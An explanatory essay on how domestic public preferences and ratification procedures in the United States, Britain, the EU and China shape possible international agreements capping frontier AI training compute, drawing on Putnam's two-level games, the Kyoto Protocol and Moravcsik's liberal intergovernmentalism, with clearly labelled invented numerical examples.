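# How domestic public preferences reach international agreements on frontier AI

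## What an agreement on frontier AI would bind states to, and who must approve it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. An international agreement on frontier AI would be a promise between governments about what those companies may build or release. Governments have signed declarations and opened talks, and in 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI and human rights, but as of October 2026 no binding treaty limits what developers may train. Whether governments agree to such a limit, and what it contains, depends partly on what people in each country want, and on how much those preferences affect what their government signs and complies with.

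### What the limits would apply to

Any rule on frontier AI needs a test for which models it covers. The usual test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the rule applies above a set threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects the main examples. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have started from the same figure.

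Regulators like this measure because a developer needs a large data centre full of specialised chips to reach 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take more than 300 years, while ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. Few companies can supply these chips. Inspectors can find such a data centre, suppliers can refuse to sell to it, and both can count the chips inside.

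Compute is still only a proxy for risk. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but that pattern could weaken. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets stronger models through each year. Two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. Specialists also disagree on whether to count compute used after a model's main training run. Drafters of international proposals have mostly chosen lower thresholds than legislators have, ranging ten-thousandfold from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A lower threshold covers many more companies and laboratories, which gives more of them a reason to fight the agreement.

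A limit on training governs whether a developer may build a model at all. A limit on deployment lets the developer build it but governs who may use it, for what, and with which safeguards. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own use can therefore escape a deployment limit, but not a training limit. A training limit mostly hurts a few developers before any customer has seen the product, whereas a deployment limit may take away something that people and businesses already use.

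Many proposals combine the two by making a developer's permission to continue training a model or release it depend on the results of safety tests. These tests are immature, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that runs them, has said they cannot certify a system as safe. It therefore matters a lot who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two approaches. Righetti, a researcher, wants tests that can persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that it is safe. If the evidence is unclear, training continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's.

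Verification is how each state checks that the others are keeping their promises. For a training limit, it would probably mean tracking chips and inspecting data centres. States would likely have to cooperate on this because the supply chain for AI hardware crosses many borders.

### The legal forms, from weakest to strongest

Governments can write the same promise into texts of very different legal weight. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes the categories of agreement used in the United States.

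The weakest form of agreement is the political declaration, a joint statement by governments that creates no legal obligation. The 1975 Helsinki Accords, which 35 nations signed during the Cold War, are an example. The understanding on AI that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in September 2026 is also a political commitment. It set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue is due to meet by November. US presidents claim the power to make such commitments without Congress. Since September 2023 the executive has had to report significant ones to Congress, except those that rest on defence or intelligence powers.

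An executive agreement binds the United States under international law without the Senate's consent. In a sole executive agreement, the president relies only on his own constitutional powers, as Nixon did for the Vietnam peace agreement of 1973.

A congressional-executive agreement is one that both houses of Congress authorise or approve by passing a law. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was approved this way. Mulligan reports estimates that executive agreements of all kinds, including congressional-executive ones, make up more than 90 per cent of US international agreements.

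The US president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present vote for it. If all hundred senators vote, thirty-four can stop it. The Senate can also attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify. Political scientists use "ratification" more broadly, for any domestic approval, formal or informal, that a government needs to make an agreement hold.

The three binding forms bind states equally under international law. Their order of strength reflects how much domestic consent each requires and, to some extent, its standing in American courts. A treaty that needs no further legislation has the same standing as a federal statute, while an executive agreement may or may not.

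The executive largely chooses an agreement's form. The State Department weighs eight factors, among them past practice, Congress's preference, any effect on U.S. state laws and whether the agreement needs new legislation. Courts have mostly not reviewed this choice. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court held that the question was political and declined to answer it.

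Arms control is an awkward precedent for frontier AI. In consenting to several arms treaties, the Senate declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties, which need a two-thirds Senate vote. A 1961 statute also allows approval by legislation. In 1972 Congress approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on offensive missiles by statute, while the treaty on missile defences went to the Senate. No one has yet tested whether a cap on training a commercial model counts as a limit on armaments. Presumably, a president who wanted to avoid the two-thirds vote would call the cap a regulation of commerce, and some senators would object. The president could also avoid that dispute by signing a non-binding agreement, and *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) points to a general drift in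 American policy toward such agreements.

### Approval in London, Brussels and Beijing

Britain, the EU and China do not use the four American categories. The table gives the nearest equivalents.

| | Political declaration | Binding, no vote in the legislature | Binding, legislature involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | President, by sole executive agreement | Both houses by statute, or two thirds of senators for a treaty |
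| United Kingdom | Ministers | Ministers, if the text needs no ratification | Ministers, unless Parliament objects within 21 sitting days |
| European Union | No vote in Parliament | Council of member governments, in most cases after consulting Parliament | Council, with Parliament's consent |
| China | Party leadership and government | State Council or a single ministry | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |

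Britain can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, ministers lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days and may then ratify it if neither has voted against it. If the Lords vote against it, ministers need only publish their reasons for ratifying it anyway. If the Commons votes against it, a new period of 21 sitting days begins, and the Commons could delay ratification indefinitely by repeating the vote. However, the government need not find time for a debate, as UK Parliament's guide *Scrutiny of international agreements* explains, and in exceptional circumstances a minister can skip the procedure. An opinion article in The House, *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, calls the country an international outlier for this reason. Members of Parliament have more control when a treaty requires a change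 in British law, because they must pass any new statute.

Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) sets out how the EU makes international agreements. The Council, which represents the member governments, authorises negotiations and signs and concludes agreements, usually by a majority based on both the number of states and their populations. The European Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field in which it shares the power to legislate. The EU passed its AI Act by that shared procedure, so an agreement covering the same subjects would very probably need Parliament's consent. Parliament gives consent by a majority of votes cast and cannot amend the text, according to EU Monitor's *Agreement procedure (ACC)*. If an AI agreement were classed as concerning only foreign and security policy, it would not need Parliament's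 consent, but any member government could usually block it, because the Council decides most matters in that field unanimously.

China's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) sets the basic rules. The State Council, which is the central government, concludes agreements. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the president then ratifies them in line with its decision. These include extradition treaties, and *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister, ratifies extradition treaty* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the committee voted in August 2026 to ratify one with Hungary. The 1990 law does not list AI agreements as a category. One would go to the committee if it were a political treaty, if it conflicted with Chinese law, or if the parties had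 agreed that it needed ratification. *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (Xinhua, 2022) describes an earlier step, in force since January 2023, which requires officials to report treaties that touch vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them. A limit on frontier AI would surely qualify, which suggests that the decisive approval comes before the legislature votes.

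### From opinion to compliance

Between a citizen's view of AI and a company's conduct under an agreement lie six steps, and demand can shrink or change at each.

1. Opinion is what people want done. It can be too weak to matter. Someone may tell a pollster that AI needs strict limits and then vote on the price of food. The weight an issue carries when people choose whom to support is its salience.
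2. Organised demand comes from firms, unions and campaign groups able to spend money and effort on one issue over time. A company with billions at stake will pay for lobbyists, and a million mildly worried voters mostly will not, so the demand that officials hear may differ from the one that pollsters record.
3. The government's position takes shape as ministers weigh that demand against security, growth and their other aims. A call to halt training may come out as a plan to make developers file reports.
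4. The interstate bargain requires another government to say yes. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between Washington and Beijing can bear, VOA reported in *US, China plan AI incident channel*.
5. Approval at home gives legislators the chance to refuse the text or change it. In 1795 the Senate would accept the Jay Treaty with Britain only after suspending an article on trade with the British West Indies. Britain ratified it anyway.
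6. Compliance depends on companies, which the agreement does not bind directly. For the new US–China incident channel to work, the technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, both governments would first need rules at home that make major developers report serious incidents. Without such rules a government could promise in good faith to pass on warnings that it never receives.

Public opinion, national preference and negotiating position are easy to confuse. Suppose public opinion in a country favours a halt to training above 10^26 operations, with 70 per cent of people telling a pollster they want one. The national preference is the government's ranking of outcomes. It would most like a verified cap that also binds its rival, would tolerate having no cap, and least wants a cap that only its own companies obey. The negotiating position is what its diplomats demand when talks open, which in this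 case is inspectors in every large data centre, though they expect to settle for an exchange of reports. All three can be sincere and still differ. The pollster did not ask whether people would want the halt if the rival refused to join, but the rival's participation is the government's main consideration.

Four accounts explain how domestic public preferences reach international agreements. They differ on whether people and groups at home limit what a government can agree to abroad, or whether leaders, rivals and the negotiations themselves shape what the country wants. In the first, negotiators do not sign what they know their legislature will reject, so the need for approval at home limits every earlier stage. In the second, the main influences are organised interests, which form the national preference, and bargaining power, which then determines the terms between states. In the third,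 leaders decide with rival powers in mind, and the public mostly follows them. In the fourth, a state's interests are not settled when talks begin, because officials and the public may change what they want as the talks go on.

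## The first view: approval at home limits what negotiators can sign

Diplomats have long known that an agreement needs support at home as well as abroad. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, built a model of this, and most later work starts from it. His opening case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept almost all of these promises.

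Putnam argued that the governments would very probably not have changed course without the summit, but that it worked only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public but privately favoured the stimulus, which his finance ministry and the central bank's leaders opposed. American officials occasionally invited their foreign colleagues to press Washington harder about its oil imports. Anyone who treated each country as a single actor with one interest would miss all of this.

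### One leader, two tables

Putnam pictures a head of government sitting at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at the first, and legislators, representatives of ministries and interest groups, and the leader's own political advisers sit at the second. A move that makes sense at one table, such as raising energy prices, may be a blunder at the other.

He splits the process into two stages for analysis. Negotiators first agree on a tentative text, and each side's constituents then vote to approve or reject it. Both countries must approve the same text, so an amendment counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it. In practice, leaders usually consult at home before they travel, and the expectation of a rejection can be enough to end the talks.

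In political scientists' broad sense of the term, ratification need not be democratic. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. If a debtor government promises the International Monetary Fund (IMF) an austerity programme and its trade unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts that as a failed ratification too. Frontier AI developers could hold a similar position, because compliance with a training cap would depend on them.

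A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that would win approval at home. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

A large win-set can also weaken a negotiator, though. Foreign negotiators can press for more concessions from someone whose constituents would accept almost anything, while a negotiator with a stubborn legislature has a good excuse for holding out. Political scientists call this Schelling's conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that bargaining power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that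 at least sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. A country that shrinks its win-set a little may get better terms, but if it shrinks the win-set too far, the two sides' win-sets no longer overlap and no agreement is possible.

Small win-sets also make broken promises more likely. Game theorists mostly worry about governments that cheat because they gain from it. Putnam adds involuntary defection, in which the negotiator means to keep the agreement but cannot get it approved or carried out at home. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not deliver on a promise he made to President Nixon about textiles. At Bonn, the other governments worried much less about whether Carter would cheat than about whether he could get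 his oil policy through. Such doubt makes agreement harder even when everyone trusts the negotiator, because a government that expects its partner to fail at home will ask for more in return or will not sign.

### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

Three things set the size of a win-set in Putnam's account: preferences and coalitions at home, political institutions, and the strategies of the negotiators.

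A legislator has to choose between the proposed text and no agreement, even if she would have preferred a different text. People who would lose little if the talks failed are therefore hard to satisfy. Putnam expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to have small win-sets, make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. With frontier AI, support for a treaty would depend heavily on what ratifiers expect to happen without one. A senator might accept a clumsy cap if she expects an unlimited race to end in disaster, but reject any cap if she expects America to win the race safely.

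The kind of disagreement at home also matters. Sometimes people want the same thing and disagree only about how much to risk for it. An American negotiator, for example, was unlikely to hear complaints that an arms treaty cut Soviet forces too deeply. This kind of division makes agreement harder, because the hawks may vote the treaty down. On other issues, some people think a deal goes too far and others think it does not go far enough. A divided country can then be easier to deal with than a united one, as Putnam shows with two possible agreements, A and B. If 45 per cent of constituents would accept only A, 45 per cent would accept only B, and 10 per cent would accept either, each agreement has 55 per cent support. If 90 per cent would accept only A, B fails, and no deal is possible with a foreign government that will accept only B. A training cap could plausibly divide people in this second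 way, with campaigners calling it too loose and developers calling it too strict.

The effective win-set also depends on who takes part in the debate. When an issue becomes political, it often draws in people who are less worried about the talks failing, which shrinks the win-set. Putnam thinks this happened in both the United States and Panama over the Panama Canal, and gives it as one reason diplomats like secrecy. Woodrow Wilson instead sought public involvement in 1919, when he toured the country to rally support for the Versailles Treaty, but he failed. Rising public attention to frontier AI could therefore make a treaty more or less likely, depending on who starts paying attention.

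Negotiators can also change the result without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose most people oppose lifting controls on oil prices, but some of them would accept it in return for jobs in export industries. No domestic politician can offer that trade if the jobs depend on faster growth abroad. An international agreement can include it, as the Bonn agreement did. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage.

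A two-thirds rule for ratification almost certainly leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority does, while strong party discipline leaves a larger one. Governments that can ignore pressure at home also have large win-sets, which makes them easier to reach agreement with but weakens their bargaining position. Diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that their public forbids a concession. By this reasoning, a Chinese negotiator would struggle to use Schelling's tactic on an American one unless outsiders could see the opposition within China.

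Negotiators can enlarge a win-set with side payments. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements to support the Panama Canal Treaty. A side payment helps only to the extent that it raises the chance of approval, so a concession to a senator who has already decided is wasted. A leader's popularity can also enlarge the win-set. But negotiators do not always want a larger win-set, and some of their tactics are hard to reverse. A president who warns voters about a "missile gap" looks firm abroad but may then find that those voters will not accept a compromise. Talk of an AI race with China could have the same effect.

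Putnam at first assumes that negotiators have no views of their own, but later drops this assumption. A leader who dislikes an agreement can refuse it even if it would pass at home. In 1919 perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept. Wilson refused them and told the French ambassador that he would consent to nothing.

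What foreigners say can also change opinion at home, an effect Putnam calls reverberation. One reluctant German came to support the 1978 stimulus because even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, had endorsed it. Dieter Hiss, the official who prepared the summit for Germany, wrote that such meetings matter when they give a strong minority the few extra supporters it needs. Foreign pressure can also cause a backlash, which Putnam thought more likely when the audience sees the foreign government as an adversary. He expected persuasion to work best between close partners and on economic questions. Neither condition fits the United States and China on frontier AI very well, so an appeal from Beijing for a training cap might reduce Senate support for it. Warnings from allies or from scientists abroad would probably be more persuasive.

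### A training cap with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the model works and estimate nothing about real senators or officials.

Suppose that the United States and China negotiate over a single number, x. A cap at x would forbid training runs of more than 10^x operations. Without an agreement, developers would train models with up to 10^28 operations, so no agreement means x = 28. In each country there is a pivotal ratifier, the person whose consent decides whether the agreement passes. The ratifier has an ideal cap, i, and puts a cost, c, on the inspections that would come with any agreement, measured on the same scale. She accepts a cap if

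|x − i| + c ≤ |28 − i|

The cap's distance from her ideal, plus the cost of inspections, must not exceed the distance between her ideal and no agreement.

For China, take i = 24.5 and c = 1.5. The no-agreement outcome is 3.5 away from the ideal cap. Subtracting 1.5 for inspections leaves 2, so China's win-set runs from 22.5 to 26.5.

In this example, c is 0.5 for the United States. If the agreement needs only a simple majority, the pivotal ratifier's ideal is 26. The no-agreement outcome is 2 away from that ideal, and inspections use up 0.5 of the distance, so the win-set runs from 24.5 to 27.5. The two countries can then agree on any cap from 24.5 to 26.5, a hundredfold range. If the agreement needs two thirds of the Senate, the pivotal ratifier is a more sceptical senator whose ideal is 27, and her win-set runs only from 26.5 to 27.5. The two countries can then agree only on a cap of 26.5,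 or about 3 × 10^26 operations. If c for the United States rises to 0.6, they cannot agree on any cap.

| American approval | Pivotal ratifier's ideal | Inspection cost | American win-set | Overlap with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 26 | 0.5 | 24.5 to 27.5 | 24.5 to 26.5 |
| Two thirds | 27 | 0.5 | 26.5 to 27.5 | 26.5 only |
| Two thirds | 27 | 0.6 | 26.6 to 27.4 | None |
| Two thirds, after opinion shifts | 26.5 | 0.6 | 25.6 to 27.4 | 25.6 to 26.5 |

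The last row shows how a shift in opinion could restore agreement. If the pivotal senator's ideal cap falls from 27 to 26.5, the countries can agree again even with the higher inspection cost. A much smaller shift, to 26.95, would also make agreement possible, but only at 26.5. That shift lowers the senator's ideal cap by about 11 per cent in operations.

The win-set changes only if the pivotal senator's own opinion shifts. If the sixty-six senators who want stricter caps than she does all lowered their ideal cap by one point, the Senate's average would fall by 0.66, a large swing toward strict limits, but the win-set would stay the same. National polls measure something closer to the average than to her opinion.

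For any ideal cap below 28, the win-set, if there is one, runs from 2i − 28 + c up to 28 − c. The ideal cap appears only in the lower end, so opinion about the right cap affects how strict an agreement the country could accept, while how loose an agreement is still worth having depends on the cost of inspections. In the deadlocked case, a Chinese preference for a stricter cap would not help, because it would add only stricter caps to China's win-set, and two thirds of the Senate would not approve those. Cutting China's inspection cost from 1.5 to 1.4 would end the deadlock by raising the top of its win-set to 26.6, where the two sides' win-sets meet. A side payment worth 0.1 to the pivotal senator would also work, but the same payment to any of the sixty-six would have no effect.

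Expectations can have a larger effect than any of these. If both ratifiers came to believe that developers would reach 10^29 operations without an agreement, and their ideals and costs stayed the same, the deadlock at an American cost of 0.6 would become an overlap from 25.6 to 27.5. A public that becomes more afraid of the race can therefore make a deal possible without wanting a stricter cap.

The example is simplified to one issue, two countries, and ratifiers who know exactly what they would accept. It also treats the lack of an agreement as equally bad for everyone with the same ideal cap, though some people may care about a cap mainly because it slows the rival.

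### When a domestic constraint helps a negotiator

Putnam argued mostly in words and cases. Later authors wrote the argument out as formal games, and Schelling's conjecture came out with conditions attached.

Whether a constraint helps a negotiator depends on what she wants. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a small win-set rules out bad agreements but may also rule out good ones. In the training cap example, if negotiators settle at the midpoint of the overlap between their win-sets, they agree on 25.5 under a simple majority rule and 26.5 under a two-thirds rule. An American negotiator who wants 27 is better off under the two-thirds rule, one who wants 26 is equally far from both results, and one who wants 25 is worse off. In *The Logic of Two-Level Games with Endogenous Domestic Coalitions*, Mo (1994) models a negotiator who has her own stake in the outcome and whose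 constituents do not all have a veto. Tighter constraints can leave her better or worse off, depending on how power is divided between her and her constituents.

*Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) models trade talks and finds that, without elections, pointing to a hawkish legislature wins concessions only if the legislature is not too hawkish. In the training cap example, the Chinese ratifier is exactly as well off at 26.5 as with no agreement, so the Americans can win no further concessions, and if the Senate became any more hawkish, no deal would be possible.

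The other side may also need its legislature's approval. Most earlier models included this constraint for only one negotiator, but Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, included it for both. If one constraint is high and the other is low or medium, the highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. When the two sides are unsure about each other's constraints, this result can reverse, and delay may leave both worse off. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, found that constraints on both sides lead to fairly even terms.

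Information about the legislature matters most for whether a deal is ratified. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, separated two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a negotiator knows what her legislature will accept but her foreign counterparts do not. Her constraint may or may not strengthen her, but it does not endanger ratification. In the second, she is unsure herself, so ratification can fail, although on average a constrained negotiator may still do better than an unconstrained one. Milner and Rosendorff get a similar result by adding an election, after which the executive cannot predict the legislature perfectly. As the executive and legislature grow further apart politically, ratification fails more often and, contrary to Schelling's conjecture, the executive loses influence over the foreign country.

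A president negotiating a training cap would face the kind of uncertainty that is dangerous in Iida's model. Senators have never voted on such a treaty and many have probably not decided what they would accept, so the White House would have to guess whether 67 of them would vote for it. Lobbyists could reduce the guesswork. *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics* (Milner and Rosendorff 1996) finds, in another trade model, that cooperation becomes more likely when interest groups inform Congress about the treaty it is considering. But the groups that know the most about training frontier AI would include the developers that the cap restricts.

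There is some evidence that domestic institutions strengthen real negotiators. Meunier and her co-authors studied trade talks between the European Union and the United States, and argue that the EU often succeeds because its unusual institutions give its negotiators bargaining power. But both sides in trade talks usually expect to trade with each other even if the talks fail, so they can risk using domestic obstacles as a bargaining tool. Negotiators who did the same over a training cap would risk ending up with no cap.

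### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. It is a good test of this view because the U.S. Senate publicly stated its conditions before the negotiators finished. On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the final text, senators voted on a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes for, none against and five senators not voting.

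In the resolution, the Senate declared that it would not ratify an agreement that bound industrialised nations but not developing ones within the same period, or one that would seriously harm the American economy, according to a newsletter from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (1997), a group that opposed the treaty. The resolution had no legal force. The title of the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) describes it as expressing "the sense of the Senate", and it concerned the conditions for becoming a signatory, so senators were objecting to the signature as well as to ratification.

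The Competitive Enterprise Institute reported that Byrd hoped the vote would give American negotiators the clout to win a truly global treaty, an application of Schelling's conjecture. Byrd had used limits set by Congress in bargaining before. Putnam recounts that Carter sent him to Germany before the 1978 Bonn summit to help convince Schmidt that Congress would never accept immediate decontrol of oil prices but could accept it by 1981. The Germans learned which promise Carter could keep and settled for it.

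At Kyoto it did not. The administration must have known the Senate's views, because a monitoring group of senators chaired by Hagel had joined the American delegation, as Byrd (1998) described in *Global Climate Change*, a speech to the Senate. Yet the protocol set no binding limits for developing countries. The Americans did obtain emissions trading, which they wanted in order to cut costs, but the voting record does not show whether the resolution helped them get it.

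Senators had expected the mismatch. According to the Congressional Record, one told the chamber later in 1997 that the terms then under negotiation could not possibly meet the resolution's conditions. Another said in a statement printed in the Record that President Clinton's announced position fell "woefully short" of them.

The United States signed the protocol anyway, in November 1998. President Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States.

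The outcome fits the model. Putnam noted that negotiators who knew the win-sets for certain would never submit an agreement that was going to lose, and Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. The 95-to-0 vote overstates the opposition, because senators who wanted a stronger treaty could support the resolution as easily as those who wanted none. But 34 opponents would have been enough to block ratification.

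The signature is harder to explain, because if approval at home limits what negotiators can sign, Clinton should not have signed. Signing did him little harm as long as he did not ask for a vote, and it let him show foreign governments and his own supporters where he stood. So approval at home limited what he could ratify, which is a weaker claim than this view usually makes. If a future president signed a cap on frontier training without sixty-seven likely Senate votes, foreign governments would be wise to remember that it might not be ratified.

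Kyoto is also poor evidence for Schelling's conjecture. A defender can plausibly explain the tactic's failure by saying that the Senate was too hawkish, as Milner and Rosendorff's condition allows, or that the developing countries' win-sets contained no binding limits, so American firmness could not have moved them. But if the only sign that a legislature was too hawkish is that the tactic failed, no case could show the condition to be wrong. A fair test would need a measure of the legislature's views taken before the talks ended.

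The other parties to Kyoto could go ahead without the United States because each of them still cut some emissions. But a cap on training frontier AI would mostly restrict companies in two countries, and if the Senate kept the United States out, the other country would have little reason to stay in.

### Vetoes and demands

The main objection to this view is that it explains vetoes much better than demands. A win-set lists the agreements that would pass if someone proposed them, but not who would propose them or why. Humphreys shows that in most of the earlier formal models, ratifiers affect the outcome only when they prefer the status quo to the deal that negotiators would otherwise have made. Ratifiers who prefer every possible deal to the status quo have no influence. Kyoto fits these models because it was a veto. The puzzle about frontier AI is why legislatures have had no binding international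 limit on training to vote on, and a theory of how they respond to proposed texts does little to explain that.

Putnam partly answers this by allowing for constituents who want an agreement more than their leader does. In early 1987 European publics were readier than their governments to accept a Soviet proposal for removing missiles, and in the early 1970s the politically active American public wanted a negotiated end to the Vietnam War more than the Nixon administration did. A leader can normally refuse, but if refusing would put his own position at risk and the other side knows it, the other side gains leverage. This is awkward for campaigners, because a public that badly wanted a training cap, and would vote on that basis, might get one sooner but on terms closer to what the rival wants.

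Humphreys offers a more formal reply. In his model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and a ratifier must approve whatever they agree on. All three prefer any agreement to none and dislike delay. Earlier models would give a ratifier with these preferences no role. But Humphreys's ratifier can look ahead, and she may reject an acceptable text because she expects a better one next time. The foreign negotiator has to allow for that, so having to satisfy the ratifier generally helps the home negotiator. The exceptions are extreme cases where the negotiators are very impatient and what they are bargaining over is hard to divide.

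With frontier AI, senators who thought any cap better than none could still reject a loose one to get a stricter one. Their veto would then act as a kind of demand. This works only if talks reopen after the rejection, and the United States never returned to the Kyoto Protocol. It also works only once negotiators have brought a text home. Both replies therefore help explain how publics and legislators can influence the terms of a negotiation already under way, but they don't explain who wanted the negotiation in the first place. Putnam wrote that any testable version of his theory would need an underlying theory of who has power at home and what they want, and he did not choose one.

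## The second view: organised interests and bargaining power set the terms

Putnam left it to others to explain who has power at home and what they want. Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist at Princeton, did so with a theory he called liberal intergovernmentalism. It is liberal because it starts with individuals and private groups, and governments act for some of them. It is intergovernmental because governments, rather than international officials, then make the deals. Jupille and Parsons (2022), in *Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?*, call it the most common theoretical reference point in three decades of work on European integration.

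Moravcsik published the theory in 1993, in an article on the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. In 1998 he tested it in *The Choice for Europe*, a book about five major decisions on European integration between 1955 and 1992. As Kleine and Pollack (2018) summarise his answer in *Liberal intergovernmentalism and its critics*, governments were mostly pursuing economic interests, and they gave up only as much sovereignty as they needed to make their promises to one another credible. Earlier scholars had explained such decisions by security fears, the ideal of a united Europe or the skill of officials in Brussels. Moravcsik explains each agreement in three stages. Groups at home form the national preference, governments bargain, and institutions hold governments to the bargain.

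### How groups at home form the national preference

In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), Moravcsik extended the first stage from Europe to world politics. He describes the state as a representative institution that coalitions of groups constantly capture and recapture. Every government represents some people more fully than others, and a tyranny may represent only the tyrant. The theory therefore covers dictatorships as well as democracies, though in a dictatorship the groups that matter may be part of the government.

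The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and would be worth $100 to each of 200 million people. The public would gain twice as much as the companies would lose. Yet each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend much time or money to gain $100. People also get the benefit whether or not they campaign for it, so each can leave the work to others.

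According to Kleine and Pollack, Moravcsik's 1993 article applied similar reasoning to international agreements. If an agreement brings large gains to a few and small costs to many, the winners organise and governments find them hard to ignore. If it brings large costs to a few and small gains to many, the losers organise instead. If nobody can tell who will win or lose, few people organise, and leaders have more room to follow their own ideas.

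European farm policy is his clearest example. In the 1960s farming employed 25 per cent of workers in France, 15 per cent in Germany and 5 per cent in Britain (Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig 2009, *Liberal Intergovernmentalism*). France had large surpluses to export and wanted privileged access to its neighbours' markets. Germany's farmers could not compete on price and wanted high price supports. Britain imported much of its food and wanted to keep buying it cheaply from the Commonwealth. Each government's position followed from the size and competitiveness of its farm sector, while the consumers and taxpayers who would pay for the subsidies had little organised representation.

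Producers do not get everything they want; if they did, subsidies would have no limit. Moravcsik (2018), in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*, stresses that governments weigh producers' demands against budgets, regulation and other aims. French farm groups, for example, would have preferred subsidies from their own government. President de Gaulle overrode them and chose a common European policy, partly because paying for farm surpluses without other countries' help would have overburdened the French budget.

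### When the public counts

In Moravcsik's later account, a diffuse public can still move a government under two conditions. The issue must be salient enough to change how swing voters vote in a general election, and some shock or trend from abroad must have made the existing policy more burdensome. He thinks that few European issues meet both conditions, but that migration does. Majorities in nearly all rich countries had opposed it for decades, and governments had been tightening their rules since the 1970s. After more than a million people crossed the Mediterranean in 2015, EU governments cooperated to restrict migration much further.

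Moravcsik expects vaguer demands to produce vaguer results. When Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty, 80 per cent of no voters either gave a main reason that was factually baseless or unrelated to Europe, or could give no reason. A second referendum reversed the result. Politicians facing such opposition can wait for it to fade, or change what they say without changing the policy. Moravcsik borrows the term "organised hypocrisy" for saying one thing and doing another.

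For frontier AI, this suggests that a general wish for safer AI would mostly produce declarations and new offices. Voters could get a particular limit if they demanded it and would change sides over it. The most likely way for the general wish to become such a demand would be an accident that voters blamed on a frontier model.

### Bargaining over ten points

In 1993 Moravcsik argued that European governments settled close to what the least willing of them would accept. In his 1998 book he replaced this with John Nash's 1950 bargaining model. In that model, the less a state needs an agreement, given what it could do alone or with other partners, the better the terms it can get.

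Suppose an agreement is worth v in total to two states, and that without it state A expects a and state B expects b. They can agree only if v is larger than a + b. Nash showed that a few conditions of fairness and consistency single out one division, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. If the states can divide the value freely, A then receives

a + (v − a − b) / 2

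Each state gets what it would have had anyway, plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

In this example with invented numbers, an agreement between A and B is worth 10 in total. A expects 6 without it and B expects 1, so the agreement adds 3. They split that gain equally, so A receives 7.5 and B receives 2.5. Then A's voters become alarmed that an unlimited AI race would end badly, and what A expects without an agreement falls to 2. The agreement now adds 7, so A receives 5.5 and B receives 4.5. B has gained 2 points without making any new argument or threat.

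| Situation | A without a deal | B without a deal | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 6 | 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Alarm in A only | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
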